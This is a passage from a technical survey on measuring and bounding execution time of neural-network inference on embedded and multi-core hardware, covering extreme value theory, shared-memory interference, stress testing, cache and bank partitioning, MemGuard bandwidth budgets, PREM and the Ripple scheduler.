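GPUs make it harder to time the parts of a program. The CPU launches kernels and continues without waiting, so a CPU timestamp may record only when the launch finished. GPU timestamps avoid this problem but omit CPU work, which the engineer has to time separately. Making the CPU wait for the GPU after every part would change the timing being measured. Despite these difficulties, Betts and Donaldson published a hybrid method for GPU programs in 2013.

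In a simpler version, the scheduler in *DARIS* (Babaei and Chantem, 2025) splits ResNet into four stages and adds up the longest recent time for each. The estimate adapts to the current load, but it falls again once a slow run is no longer recent. Babaei and Chantem use it for soft deadlines and do not claim a guarantee.

### Extreme value theory

Testing directly for very rare overruns takes years, so some engineers fit a curve to the slowest measured times and extend it to rarer ones. The result, called a probabilistic WCET, gives an execution time for each exceedance probability (the chance that a run takes longer than that time). The curve's shape comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample much as the normal distribution describes averages. Berezovskyi and colleagues applied the theory to GPU kernels in 2014.

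There are two ways to select the data. The block maxima method divides the runs into groups of, say, 1,000 and keeps the slowest run from each. Under fairly general conditions, these maximums approximately follow a generalized extreme value distribution. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every run slower than a threshold u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it:

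P(X > x) = q · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here X is the execution time, q is the share of runs above the threshold u, σ sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets the shape. If ξ is negative, the execution time has a ceiling at u − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes q · exp(−(x − u)/σ), so the probability falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, so very long runs remain possible. For block maxima, these three cases correspond to the Weibull, Gumbel and Fréchet families. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) cites a study in which execution times could follow any of the three, so choosing one in advance can give an unsafe estimate.

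Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs take longer than 8 ms, and that the fit gives σ = 0.2 ms. The table shows the effect of the shape:

| Shape ξ | Time exceeded once in 100,000 runs | Time exceeded once in a billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 9.0 ms | 9.6 ms |
| 0 | 9.4 ms | 11.2 ms |
| 0.1 | 10.0 ms | 16.0 ms |

With 100 runs above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data cannot reliably distinguish these three cases. Their execution-time estimates differ by 1 ms at one overrun in 100,000 and by more than 6 ms at one in a billion.

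*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) fitted such tails to 10,000 frames for each operating profile of a radar system. The system's usual time limit was the 99.9th percentile plus 5%. According to the fits, a limit that only one frame in a million would exceed is 0.4 to 1.3 ms higher. The shape parameters were between −0.12 and −0.08, which suggests that the times have an upper bound. If the fits used the slowest 1% of frames, the standard error of each parameter would be about 0.09, roughly as large as the parameter itself, but the agreement between profiles makes a heavy tail less likely. The paper describes its deadline results as empirical, not as a proof.

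### When the extrapolation fails

The method assumes that runs are independent, that they all come from the same distribution, and that the tests represent normal use. Real systems often violate the first two assumptions. A slow run may leave a queue that delays the next one, and the distribution gradually changes as the chip warms. *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (Toba, Yano and Azumi, 2025) cites experiments on a commercial multi-core processor that often failed to meet the theory's requirements. *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) reports similar failures in earlier work, along with some cases where the theory helped.

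Supporters reply that an analyst can check the assumptions. Successive times should show no correlation, the first and second halves of the test should have the same distribution, and the fitted curve should match the slowest measured runs. If a check fails, the analyst should not extrapolate. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (2026) follows this rule and treats the fitted values as diagnostics, not timing estimates. If slow runs come in bursts, the analyst can keep only the slowest run from each burst, but the result then describes how often bursts occur. Passing the checks does not prove the assumptions, since a short test may miss a slow drift.

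Another objection concerns the threshold. A low one includes ordinary runs that do not belong to the tail, a high one leaves too few runs to fit, and no definitive rule exists for choosing between them. One response is to use an inequality that needs no threshold. For any positive k,

P(X ≥ b) ≤ E[Xᵏ] / bᵏ

where E[Xᵏ] is the average of the execution time raised to the power k. The inequality holds because every run of at least b adds at least bᵏ to the total. For example, if the average time is 7 ms, then with k = 1 at most half of the runs can take 14 ms or longer. Higher powers often give tighter limits, but a few extreme runs can inflate the average. Toba and colleagues therefore replaced the power with a function based on the arctangent, which levels off for large values.

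They tested this on five functions from Autoware, using 10,000 runs to estimate the execution time that one run in 100,000 would exceed. The estimates were all 12% to 37% higher than the times found from a record of a million runs. They could not check rarer events because collecting the million runs had taken about two weeks. The inequality always holds for the true average, but an analyst has only the average of the test runs, which will be too low if those runs missed a rare stall.

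Neither method can predict a delay whose cause was absent from the tests. If Sinha and colleagues had stopped testing before the 98 ms stall, a curve fitted to the remaining runs of EfficientNet-B0 would probably have put the worst case at a few milliseconds. Statistical checks can't reveal a missing cause, so the engineer has to list the possible causes of delay, such as driver activity, hot chips and other programs, and test each one at its worst. Other programs can cause large delays. In *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (Zhao and Georgantas, 2025), some kernels took about 1.5 times as long as they had when profiled, after a second batch was allowed to share the GPU.

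## Measuring the slowdown caused by shared memory

A program can slow a neural network without using the same core or GPU, because both send requests along the same path to main memory. Engineers call this delay "interference" and each piece of shared hardware that can cause it an "interference channel". A single memory request passes through several of these channels.

### The path of a memory request

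Suppose a program on one core of a four-core chip loads a number. The core first checks its own small cache, then a larger cache that all four cores share. If the number is in neither, the request crosses the interconnect to the memory controller, which reads the number from DRAM. Other programs can delay the request at each shared stage.

The shared cache has limited space, so another program's data can evict the line that holds the number. A read that would have taken about a dozen cycles then takes hundreds. A core's private cache does not fully protect the number from eviction. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, point out that on the Raspberry Pi 4, every line in a private cache must also be in the shared one. Evicting a line from the shared cache can therefore remove it from the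 private cache too.

The cache also has a fixed number of slots for tracking misses. Each slot holds one request while the data comes from DRAM, which lets the cache keep serving other requests. A separate writeback buffer holds modified lines on their way out to DRAM. Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, explain that when either the slots or the buffer fill up, the whole cache stops accepting requests, so even a program whose data is all in the cache has to wait.

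DRAM consists of banks, and each bank can have only one row of data open at a time. Reading from an open row typically takes about 15 ns. If a different row is open, the memory must first close it and open the right one. Each of these steps also typically takes about 15 ns, which brings the total to about 45 ns. Two programs that use different rows of the same bank can keep closing each other's rows.

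The memory controller can add a much longer delay by reordering requests. Many controllers serve requests for open rows first, because this moves the most data per second. If another program sends 100 requests for an open row and each takes 5 ns, an earlier request for a closed row in the same bank can wait 500 ns before the controller starts serving it, which takes another 45 ns.

| Where the request waits | What other programs do to cause the delay | Does dividing up the shared cache prevent it? |
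|---|---|---|
| Cache space | Load data that evicts the line | Yes |
| Miss-tracking slots | Miss the cache many times at once | No |
| Writeback buffer | Modify many lines | No |
| Cache bank | Send many requests to the same bank | No |
| Interconnect | Transfer large amounts of data | No |
| DRAM bank | Open other rows | No |
| Memory controller | Keep reading from an open row | No |

Cache partitioning gives each core its own share of the cache. It can reduce the number of requests that go to DRAM, but it doesn't help the requests that still go there. Bechtel and Yun tested it on a Raspberry Pi 3 with a program that repeatedly read data from the shared cache while three other cores wrote to memory continuously. Partitioning cut the program's cache miss rate from 20.25% to 0.32%, but the program still ran more than 300 times slower than it did alone. They also ran eight benchmarks that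 were more realistic, and seven slowed down more with partitioning than without it, perhaps because each core had only a quarter of the cache.

Even when a cache is partitioned, tasks can also slow each other down by competing for its banks, which each serve a limited number of requests at a time. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which a task with its own core and cache partition ran up to 10 times slower when another program saturated the bank the task was using. The task did not slow down when the two programs used different banks, which rules out the interconnect as the cause.

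### How to run a stress test

Engineers measure interference by running the task next to programs written to overload the shared hardware:

1. List every shared resource. Khelassi and colleagues built a model of the Raspberry Pi 4 from its manuals and traced which requests could meet. They had to treat its GPU as a single block because the manuals say so little about it.
2. Write a stress program, or stressor, for each resource. The simplest one steps through an array larger than the shared cache and touches one value per cache line, so that nearly every access goes to DRAM. If it reads, it occupies miss-tracking slots. If it writes, it also fills the writeback buffer, because every modified line has to go back to DRAM.
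3. Run the task alone, then against each stressor on one core, on several cores and in combination. With three types of stressor and three free cores, there are ten combinations that use every core. Khelassi and colleagues ran each program 100 times alone and 100 times under stress.
4. Use hardware counters to confirm that the stressors produced the intended traffic, and to find out why the task slowed down.

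The counters help distinguish the causes. If the task's cache misses increase, other programs are evicting its data. If the number of misses stays the same but each takes longer, the delay is beyond the cache, in a queue or in DRAM. If a program that hardly uses memory slows down as well, the chip may have lowered its clock speed.

If the system has a GPU, the test also needs a GPU stressor, and the cameras should be running. Grover and colleagues note that image processors and USB controllers write directly to memory in bursts, which the hardware often prioritizes. Inference can therefore stall even when average traffic is well below the memory's bandwidth limit.

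### Mild stressors and false confidence

A stress test can miss most of the slowdown if the stressor is too mild. In *Do Your Cores Play Nicely?*, Iorga, Sorensen and Donaldson (2018) first hand-wrote a cache stressor for the Raspberry Pi 3 that accessed a 512 kB array, the size of the shared cache, one line at a time. Copies running on three cores slowed a program on the fourth, which adds two lists of numbers, by a factor of 1.14. They then let a search program vary the array size, the step and the order of reads and writes for two hours. The best stressor it found slowed the same program by a factor of 10.08.

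Suppose an inference task takes 40 ms alone, has a 50 ms deadline and is equally sensitive to memory interference. The first stressor suggests a worst case of 46 ms, so the task appears safe, but the second gives 403 ms. The search had produced a 20 MB array and a step of 262 bytes, values that Iorga and colleagues could not link to any feature of the chip. The larger array probably caused a greater slowdown because it does not fit in the cache, so its writes keep filling the writeback buffer.

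Bechtel and Yun's results on the same type of board support this explanation. Stressors that only read memory slowed a set of vision benchmarks by at most 2.3 times, while stressors that wrote to it slowed them by up to 81 times. The program that read from the shared cache slowed by up to 346 times. If a cache hit normally takes 12 cycles, as in their simulations, each access took about 4,150 cycles, or 3.5 µs. That is far longer than one DRAM access, so the requests must have been waiting behind many others.

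To test the cause, Bechtel and Yun simulated a similar chip that could never run out of miss-tracking slots. The slowdown still occurred and shrank as they enlarged the writeback buffer. Prefetchers, which load data before a program needs it, made the slowdown more than four times worse. This may be why the older Raspberry Pi 2, which prefetches less, hardly slowed down.

Before this work, researchers had expected such simple cores to suffer less than out-of-order cores, which start later instructions while earlier ones wait for data. The largest slowdown Bechtel and Yun cite from earlier work was 21 times, on out-of-order cores that had run out of slots for tracking cache misses. A year later, *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2020) reported slowdowns of up to 56 times on out-of-order chips, using stressors that accounted for how addresses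 map to DRAM.

These figures come from programs written to cause interference on small, cheap boards, so they are not typical of a car's software. They show that a slowdown measured on one chip is a poor predictor of the slowdown on another. A stressor that causes a larger slowdown might always exist, so Iorga and colleagues describe measured slowdowns as lower bounds on the worst case.

### GPU traffic on the DGX Spark

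In the older experiments, CPU cores slowed one another. On newer chips with unified memory, which the CPU and GPU share, a language model running on the GPU can slow every CPU core. Zhang and Ma ran four CPU tasks that a robot might need on a DGX Spark: mapping obstacles, finding nearby points in a laser scan, estimating distances from two cameras, and searching stored memories. The tasks ran 1.7 to 2.5 times slower while a language model generated text on the GPU. On a server with an H200, a datacentre GPU that has its own memory, the model had no effect on them.

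Zhang and Ma then looked for the cause with simpler programs:

| Measurement on the CPU | Little or no GPU traffic to DRAM | Heavy GPU traffic to DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for one load | 126 ns | 284 ns |
| Bandwidth of a program reading memory | 150 GB/s | 85 GB/s |
| Bandwidth of a single thread | 30 GB/s | 6.6 GB/s |

In the first test, each load needed the result of the previous one, so the core could not overlap them. A million such loads would take 126 ms with the GPU idle and 284 ms with it busy. The cache miss rate barely changed, which rules out eviction as the cause of the slowdown. A program that only did arithmetic ran as fast as before, so the clock had not slowed either.

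In the second test, the CPU's bandwidth stayed at 150 GB/s as long as the GPU's data fitted in the GPU's own 24 MB cache, and fell to about 85 GB/s once it did not. Overloading another 16 MB cache on the chip did not change the point at which this happened. These results suggest that the contention occurs in DRAM and the queues in front of it. Zhang and Ma had to infer this from experiments because software cannot read the counters in the DGX Spark's memory controller.

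The single thread lost 78% of its bandwidth while the language model was running, even though total traffic was still about 50 GB/s below the peak. A core can have only a limited number of memory requests in flight, so if each takes 4.5 times as long, its bandwidth falls by the same factor. The GPU has thousands of threads that can send requests, and the chip seems to divide bandwidth according to how many requests each side has waiting. An engineer who only checked that average traffic stayed below the memory's limit would miss this slowdown.

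The amount of data a task moves is also a poor guide to its sensitivity. The two-camera distance estimate was the most sensitive task in the deadline tests, though it moved only 0.37 GB per job, compared with about 1.1 GB for obstacle mapping. By contrast, running three of the CPU tasks together raised their 99th-percentile times by only 2% to 7%.

Zhang and Ma set each task's deadline by measuring its 99th-percentile time with the GPU idle and multiplying that by a safety factor. They then ran a language model and a vision-language model on the GPU without restricting either. The worst-affected task missed 99.7% of its deadlines with a factor of 1.5 and 17% with a factor of 2. A margin based on tests with an idle GPU can therefore fail almost completely. Their Ripple scheduler addresses this problem.

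These results concern CPU tasks slowed by a GPU. In the medical-device experiment described earlier, CPU load slowed GPU inference only slightly. That load may not have used much memory, however, so GPU inference still needs to be tested under heavy memory traffic.

### An untraceable figure for diffusion policies

Grover and colleagues report a severe slowdown of this second kind in diffusion policies, which are robot controllers that generate movements by denoising. Under realistic sensor load, they write, memory contention alone can cut these controllers from about 30 frames per second to between 6 and 12. They cite no study for these figures. Their next sentence cites *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (Gholami, Kim and colleagues, 2021), but that paper reviews ways to store numbers in fewer bits, and it appeared two years before *Diffusion Policy*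 (2023), the paper they cite for this type of controller.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. It classifies diffusion policies as limited mainly by arithmetic, which should make them less sensitive to memory contention. It also reports that unoptimized diffusion policies often run at only one or two updates per second on embedded hardware.

A rough calculation makes the claim even less plausible for a fast board. Six cameras that each send 30 colour images of 1920×1080 pixels per second produce 1.1 GB/s. If software copies every image twice, the initial write, the copies and the final read bring the traffic to about 6.7 GB/s. That is 3% of the 205 GB/s memory bandwidth of a Jetson AGX Orin, though it would be 27% on a board with 25 GB/s. Bursts can cause more delay than the same traffic spread evenly, but a drop of 60% to 80% would need direct evidence.

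The one relevant experiment, in *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026), found a different bottleneck. It compared image capture with and without copying, using three cameras on an entry-level Jetson. Neither method lost any of 1,800 frames, and both ran at the cameras' rate of about 10 frames per second. Avoiding the copies reduced peak memory use by only 2.1% but lowered the peak load on the busiest core by 21 percentage points. The cameras were slow and the comparison did not time the controller under memory pressure, so it does not disprove the survey's claim. Without a published measurement, the 6–12 figure is not a sound basis for setting a margin.

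### Predicting interference between operators

Testing every combination of programs soon becomes impractical, so researchers have tried to predict the slowdown from measurements of each program alone. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PairSight*, did this for two networks that share an A100, a datacentre GPU. Each network had its own streaming multiprocessors (the GPU's compute blocks), but both used the same second-level cache and DRAM. The researchers worked with operators, the individual steps of a network, and approximated an operator's time as

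T ≈ C + N · (L + Q)

where C is the computing time, N the number of accesses to the shared cache and DRAM, L the normal delay per access, and Q the extra delay caused by the other network. A GPU can hide some of this waiting by switching to other threads, so the example below counts only accesses that it cannot hide.

| Operator | C (µs) | N | Time alone, L = 0.4 µs | Time with Q = 0.3 µs | Slowdown |
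|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly arithmetic | 56 | 10 | 60 µs | 63 µs | 1.05× |
| Mostly memory access | 20 | 100 | 60 µs | 90 µs | 1.5× |

In the measurements, operators dominated by arithmetic hardly slowed down beside any other operator, while most of those dominated by memory access slowed down beside both types. A common rule of thumb pairs one of each type on the assumption that they will not interfere, so it underestimates the delay to the memory-dominated operator. One operator's slowdown ranged from negligible to more than a factor of two, depending on what ran beside it.

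PairSight uses decision trees trained on measured pairs. Its inputs for every operator in both networks are the operator's running time when run alone, its DRAM traffic and three counts of how often threads had to wait. On test data from the same six networks, its average error was 4.3%, compared with 19.0% for a rule based on operator type, and 90.6% of predictions were within 10% of the measured time. When Liu and colleagues left the Llama language models out of the training data, the error on those models rose to 30.2%. Adding 100 new experiments for each pair of networks reduced it to 13.5%.

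Such a model is useful for deciding which networks to run together, but its predictions are not bounds, because nothing limits the error on a particular pair. If it predicts 45 ms for a network with a 50 ms deadline, the network will be late if the prediction is more than 10% too low. In the tests, roughly one prediction in eleven was more than 10% too high or too low. The errors also depend on the particular combination of operators, so a pair that the model misjudges could be late on every frame.

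Khelassi and colleagues tried to make errors safer by penalizing underestimates more heavily during training. Their model uses a record of a CPU program's instructions to predict how much the program will slow down. Its accuracy was 42% before they trained it to focus on instructions that use the shared cache, and 72% afterward. For matrix multiplications of various sizes, it never predicted less than the measured slowdown. But they measured the slowdown using their own stressors, and a stronger one could cause a slowdown greater than both the measurement and the prediction. They intend the model to be used for guiding compilers and deciding which tasks to keep apart, where an occasional error matters less.

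A model that keeps learning while the system runs can still fail when a new kind of traffic appears. Zhang and Ma's scheduler estimates how much each gigabyte of GPU traffic delays each CPU task, and aims to keep late jobs to at most 2%. When they added a three-second GPU memory copy that the scheduler did not control, 3.2% to 3.7% of each CPU task's jobs were late over the 100-second test. Four of the 40 vision-language frames were also late.

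The formula above can give a bound if every term in it is an upper limit. For example, if a task takes at most 30 ms alone, makes at most 100,000 accesses to shared memory, and other programs can delay each access by at most 200 ns, interference adds at most 20 ms and the bound is 50 ms. This is valid only on timing-compositional hardware, where adding the separate worst cases is safe. For simple CPU code, static analysis can find an upper limit on the number of accesses. The maximum delay per access depends on how the memory controller orders requests and how much traffic it accepts from other programs, so the engineer has to know the ordering rules and restrict that traffic.

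## Limiting memory interference on existing chips

Engineers can reduce memory interference on an existing chip by dividing its cache and DRAM between tasks, limiting how much data each core transfers, or making tasks use memory at different times. Each method works on only some interference channels, and many chips lack the hardware or documentation needed for at least one method.

### Dividing the shared cache

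A shared cache is a grid of rows, called sets, and columns, called ways. The address of a piece of data determines its set, and the data can go into any way of that set. Way partitioning gives each core its own ways, while page colouring gives each core its own sets.

Way partitioning needs hardware support. Many recent Arm chips have it in the DynamIQ Shared Unit, which connects the cores and contains their shared cache. In *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) tested this unit on two Rockchip processors and NVIDIA's Orin. The unit divides 16 ways into four groups, so a cluster of up to eight cores can have at most four separate partitions. The firmware blocked access to the unit's settings by default, so the team had to modify the firmware.

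Page colouring needs only a change to the operating system or hypervisor, which decides where in physical memory each 4 kB page goes. On AMD's ZCU102 board, address bits 6 to 15 select the cache set, and the operating system controls every bit from 12 upward. Bits 12 to 15 therefore give 16 colours, each covering 64 kB of the 1 MB cache. A task limited to four colours can use only a quarter of the cache, but also only a quarter of main memory. The method fails if the chip scrambles the address bits in an undocumented way.

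Neither method was consistently better in the tests. On the Rockchip RK3568, a program that tracks objects in video slowed by up to 1.28 times beside a stressor that read memory, but by at most 1.09 times when it had half the cache to itself. Against a stressor that wrote to memory, partitioning increased the slowdown from 1.59 times to between 1.63 and 1.68 with half the cache, and to about 2.8 with a quarter. This is partly because a stressor confined to a smaller share of the cache sends more requests to DRAM. On the Orin, all the clusters still share another 4 MB cache after their own caches are partitioned.

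### Dividing the DRAM banks

The operating system can also give tasks pages from different DRAM banks, so that they don't close each other's rows. This is simple on a Raspberry Pi 4, where address bits 12 to 14 select one of eight banks and each page lies in a single bank. It is much harder on the Jetson AGX Orin, which has 256 banks. Each of the eight bits in its bank number depends on seven to nine address bits. Some of those address bits are below bit 12, so a single page spreads over several banks. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, worked out this layout by timing pairs of addresses, because two addresses in the same bank take longer to read.

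Bank partitioning leaves the memory controller's queues and the data bus shared. It also reduces the number of banks each task can use in parallel. If four cores divide the eight banks of a Raspberry Pi 4 equally, each gets two banks and a quarter of the memory.

### Controls built into the chip

Intel's Resource Director Technology (RDT) can partition cache ways and limit memory bandwidth. Many Xeon server processors and some Core and Atom chips support the cache part, but only Xeon Scalable servers and the Snow Ridge chip family support the bandwidth limits. Sohal, Bechtel and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Intel Resource Director Technology (RDT)*, tested both parts on two generations of server. A cache partition kept the miss rate steady on the newer server however many other cores were busy, but on the older one misses rose sharply once about 11 other cores were active.

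The bandwidth limits were weaker. On the newer server, 31 other cores reading memory cut one core's bandwidth by 80%. With those cores at the tightest setting, the loss was still 36%, enough to make a memory-bound task take 1.6 times as long. The control also can't limit reads and writes separately. Sohal and colleagues concluded that software methods might still suit real-time work better.

Arm's equivalent is Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM). *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) reported no known commercial chip that implemented it as of May 2025. Even if a processor supports MPAM, the firmware has to enable it, and the DGX Spark's firmware does not. Arm also leaves many details to the chip maker, so engineers have to test each implementation.

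Some chips have interconnect regulators that limit requests at the point where a device or group of cores connects. They can restrict accelerators and cameras, which software running on the cores cannot throttle directly. In *Profile-driven Memory Bandwidth Management for Accelerators and CPUs in QoS-enabled Platforms*, Sohal, Tabish and colleagues manage the memory bandwidth of accelerators and CPUs together on such chips. If several cores share one connection, though, the regulator limits only their total traffic. Zuepke, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) write in *ETM²* that few embedded chips have these regulators and that their behaviour is often hard to predict.

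### Bandwidth budgets with MemGuard

Most processors can count cache misses and raise an interrupt when the count reaches a set value. Yun, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *MemGuard*, used this to limit each core's bandwidth from within Linux:

1. At the start of an interval, MemGuard gives the core a budget of memory transfers and sets the counter to match.
2. Each miss in the last cache before DRAM uses up one transfer, normally 64 bytes.
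3. When the budget runs out, the counter interrupts the core. MemGuard then starts a high-priority thread that only does arithmetic, which keeps other programs off the core.
4. A timer ends the interval, refills the budget and lets the programs continue.

A limit of 1 GB/s with a refill every 1 ms allows

10⁹ × 0.001 / 64 = 15,625 transfers per interval

If a core may read 1 MB from memory in each 1 ms period, a program that reads at 5 GB/s uses up this budget in 0.2 ms and then waits 0.8 ms. Counting only cache misses overlooks the modified lines that a core writes back to memory, so later versions of this method have separate budgets for reads and writes.

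The budget applies to each core rather than to each task. *Protecting Memory-Performance Critical Sections in Soft Real-Time Applications* (2015) points out that this makes it hard to choose a budget for a core that runs programs with different needs.

Shorter intervals prevent long bursts of traffic but also delay short ones. At 1 GB/s, a 32 µs interval allows only 500 transfers. A program that reads 64 kB at 5 GB/s normally needs 12.8 µs, but under this budget it stops halfway and finishes after 38.4 µs, even though its average bandwidth over a millisecond is low. With a 1 ms interval it would not have to stop, but another core could send all 15,625 of its transfers in one burst. That burst could seriously delay a task with a 100 µs period, but its timing within the millisecond would hardly affect a 50 ms inference task.

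Shorter intervals also cause more interrupts. An earlier comparison found that a program took 1.79 times as long under MemGuard with a 32 µs interval and 1.04 times as long with a 1 ms interval, even when it never exceeded its budget. Chen, Yun and Mancuso (2026), in *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead*, traced most of the slowdown at 32 µs to an old version of MemGuard that handled all the timing on the core running the test program. With the current version, the program took 1.09 times as long at 32 µs.

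Other regulators avoid some of these interrupts. MemPol reads the counters from a separate processor and halts cores through the chip's debugging interface, but a core can exceed its budget between two readings. ETM² uses the tracing hardware in Arm cores to count transfers and raise an interrupt as soon as the budget runs out. It needs an interrupt line that the Orin does not provide, and manufacturers usually disable the tracing hardware in finished products for security reasons.

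### Average and guaranteed bandwidth

Budgets can support a guarantee only if the memory can serve all of them even when requests arrive in the worst pattern. In that pattern, every request needs a different row of the same bank. On typical embedded boards, a bank can open a new row only about once every 60 ns, which gives a guaranteed bandwidth of

64 bytes / 60 ns = 1.07 GB/s

Newer memory has more banks, but each bank is hardly faster. Sullivan and colleagues measured 1.04 GB/s on the Jetson AGX Orin, about 0.5% of its 204.8 GB/s peak. Yun and colleagues measured 1.2 GB/s on an older desktop PC with a peak of 6.4 GB/s.

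The combined budgets of all cores must not exceed this figure. In one test, programs that read memory heavily halved the speed of another program. Budgets of 1.0 GB/s for that program and 0.2 GB/s for its competitors removed the slowdown.

With such budgets, an engineer can calculate a bound. Suppose an inference task on one core takes at most 10 ms alone and stays within its own budget. The other cores may together make 9,375 transfers per 1 ms interval (0.6 GB/s), and each transfer delays the task by at most 60 ns, or 0.5625 ms per interval. A task that runs for R ms overlaps at most ⌈R⌉ + 1 intervals, so

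R = 10 + (⌈R⌉ + 1) × 0.5625

Solving this by trial, as for the response-time equation, gives 24.6 ms. The result holds only on timing-compositional hardware. A full analysis would also account for delays from DRAM refresh and from the memory switching between reading and writing.

The bandwidth that a hard guarantee of this kind provides is far too low for large models. Reading the weights for one Qwen3-8B token at 1.04 GB/s would take about 15 seconds. A designer can instead set budgets from the bandwidth that ordinary programs achieve, but then the guarantee fails if many requests need the same bank. Sullivan and colleagues wrote a program that deliberately directs its requests to the same bank and severely slows other cores with very little total traffic.

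MemGuard can also lend unused budget to other cores. This made a background program 3.8 times faster and slowed the protected one by 3%. However, MemGuard has to predict how much each core will need, and a wrong prediction can leave a core without enough budget. Yun and colleagues report an error rate below 5%, which is acceptable only for soft deadlines.

Giving each bank its own budget would waste less bandwidth than ordinary regulation. In a simulated chip, this gave unprotected programs an average of 5.74 times the throughput they had under ordinary regulation, with the same protection for real-time tasks. It needs new hardware, so it is not an option on existing chips.

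### Separating memory access from computation

The predictable execution model (PREM), which Pellizzoni and colleagues proposed in 2011, avoids contention by scheduling memory access explicitly. The programmer or compiler divides a task into pieces that each load their data into local memory, compute without using DRAM, and write back the results. The scheduler lets only one core load or write at a time.

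Neural-network layers suit this model because their memory accesses are known in advance. Take the convolution from the first section, with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 100×100 grid, and split its output into ten strips of ten rows. The filter extends one row beyond each edge of a strip, so a strip needs up to 12 rows of input:

| Phase | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Load input | 76.8 kB | 15 µs |
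| Compute | 36.9 million multiplications | 737 µs |
| Write output | 64 kB | 13 µs |

The times assume that a core transfers 5 GB/s and does 50 billion multiplications per second. With the 37 kB of weights, which stay in place, a strip needs 178 kB of local memory. Each core uses DRAM for only 28 µs out of 765 µs, so several cores can work on different strips without waiting if they start at different times:

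```
core 1   LCCCCCCCCCCWLCCCCCCCCCCW
core 2   ..LCCCCCCCCCCWLCCCCCCCCC
core 3   ....LCCCCCCCCCCWLCCCCCCC

L  load    C  compute    W  write
```

The cost is small here. Neighbouring strips share rows, so the cores read 18% more input than they would without the split.

PREM helps least with the layers that depend most on memory, such as fully connected layers. Loading 128 kB of a fully connected layer's weights takes 26 µs, but using them takes less than 3 µs. If four cores took turns loading data, each would spend most of its time waiting.

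Neural accelerators often load the next tile while computing the current one, as *PREMA* (2019) describes. Each tile then takes about as long as the slower of the two steps, and local memory must hold two tiles. On an ordinary CPU, the local memory is a cache, and the hardware may evict data that the program has just loaded or fetch more data during a compute phase. PREM is therefore easier to enforce on chips with scratchpads.

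### Ripple, a scheduler for a chip without bandwidth counters

The regulators above count CPU traffic, so they can't stop a GPU from slowing the CPU. This interference is hard to limit on the DGX Spark because its firmware provides no memory-controller counters and its GPU reports no DRAM traffic. The obvious settings barely help. Cutting the GPU's clock from 2.4 to 1.1 GHz shortened the CPU tasks' median times by only 7% but halved the speed of token generation.

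Zhang and Ma designed Ripple to work without these counters. It relies on the number of bytes each layer of a model reads and the time each CPU job finishes, both of which are already available to the software.

Ripple first divides GPU inference into units of about one layer. A full pass of Qwen3-8B takes longer than some of the CPU tasks' deadlines, so pausing only between passes would be too late for those tasks. One layer reads 0.386 GB, and a unit took 1.7 to 8.4 ms in tests.

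For each CPU task, Ripple then estimates

completion time = a + κ · C

where a is the job's duration without GPU traffic, C is the amount of data the GPU reads during the job, and κ is the delay per gigabyte. If D is the deadline and m a safety margin, the GPU may read

A = (D − a − m) / κ

Suppose a job has a 60 ms deadline, takes 40 ms without GPU traffic and takes 2 ms longer for each gigabyte of that traffic. A 4 ms margin leaves 16 ms for interference, so the allowance is 16 / 2 = 8 GB, enough for 20 layers. If the GPU instead read continuously at 220 GB/s, the job would take about 71 ms and miss its deadline.

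Ripple releases the allowance gradually while the job runs. If several CPU jobs are active, it starts GPU work only when that work fits the smallest remaining budget, and it subtracts the work's bytes from every job's budget. Once no protected job is active, the GPU can run without this limit.

After each job, Ripple compares the actual completion time with its estimate and updates a, κ and the margin. In one test, two extra programs read memory for 50 seconds at a time. During those periods, the task that finds nearby points in a laser scan missed 0.6% and 1.0% of its deadlines with the updates, compared with 60% and 67% without them.

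The main experiments ran three CPU tasks beside a language model and a vision-language model, in four combinations. Zhang and Ma set most deadlines using the safety factor described earlier, with values from 1.1 to 2, and allowed each CPU task to miss 2% of its deadlines. The table shows one combination. Each cell gives the language model's tokens per second, followed by the highest miss rate among the CPU tasks.

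| Method | Deadline factor 1.1 | Factor 1.5 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple | 4.06; 0.82% | 7.00; 0.78% | 8.44; 0.08% |
| SiGAMMA | 6.16; 99.98% | 6.16; 21.50% | 6.16; 0.02% |
| Pausing between full passes | 8.03; 98.92% | 8.03; 84.20% | 8.03; 1.08% |
| No control | 9.55; 100% | 9.55; 99.72% | 9.55; 17.27% |

SiGAMMA, which comes from earlier work on PREM, keeps the GPU occupied with a program that does no useful work whenever the CPU needs memory. Here it blocked the GPU throughout each CPU job, not just during memory phases, so the result is not a fair test of PREM itself.

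Across all four combinations and seven deadline settings, Ripple's worst miss rate was 1.05%, and the vision-language model met every deadline. Ripple reduced the language model's speed by 12% at the loosest deadline in the table and by 57% at the tightest. It also occupies one fast CPU core and requires changes to the inference software. Simpler methods can be enough when deadlines are loose. In the least demanding combination, a scheduler designed for phones also met the CPU target at a factor of 2 and generated 10.55 tokens per second, compared with Ripple's 9.44.

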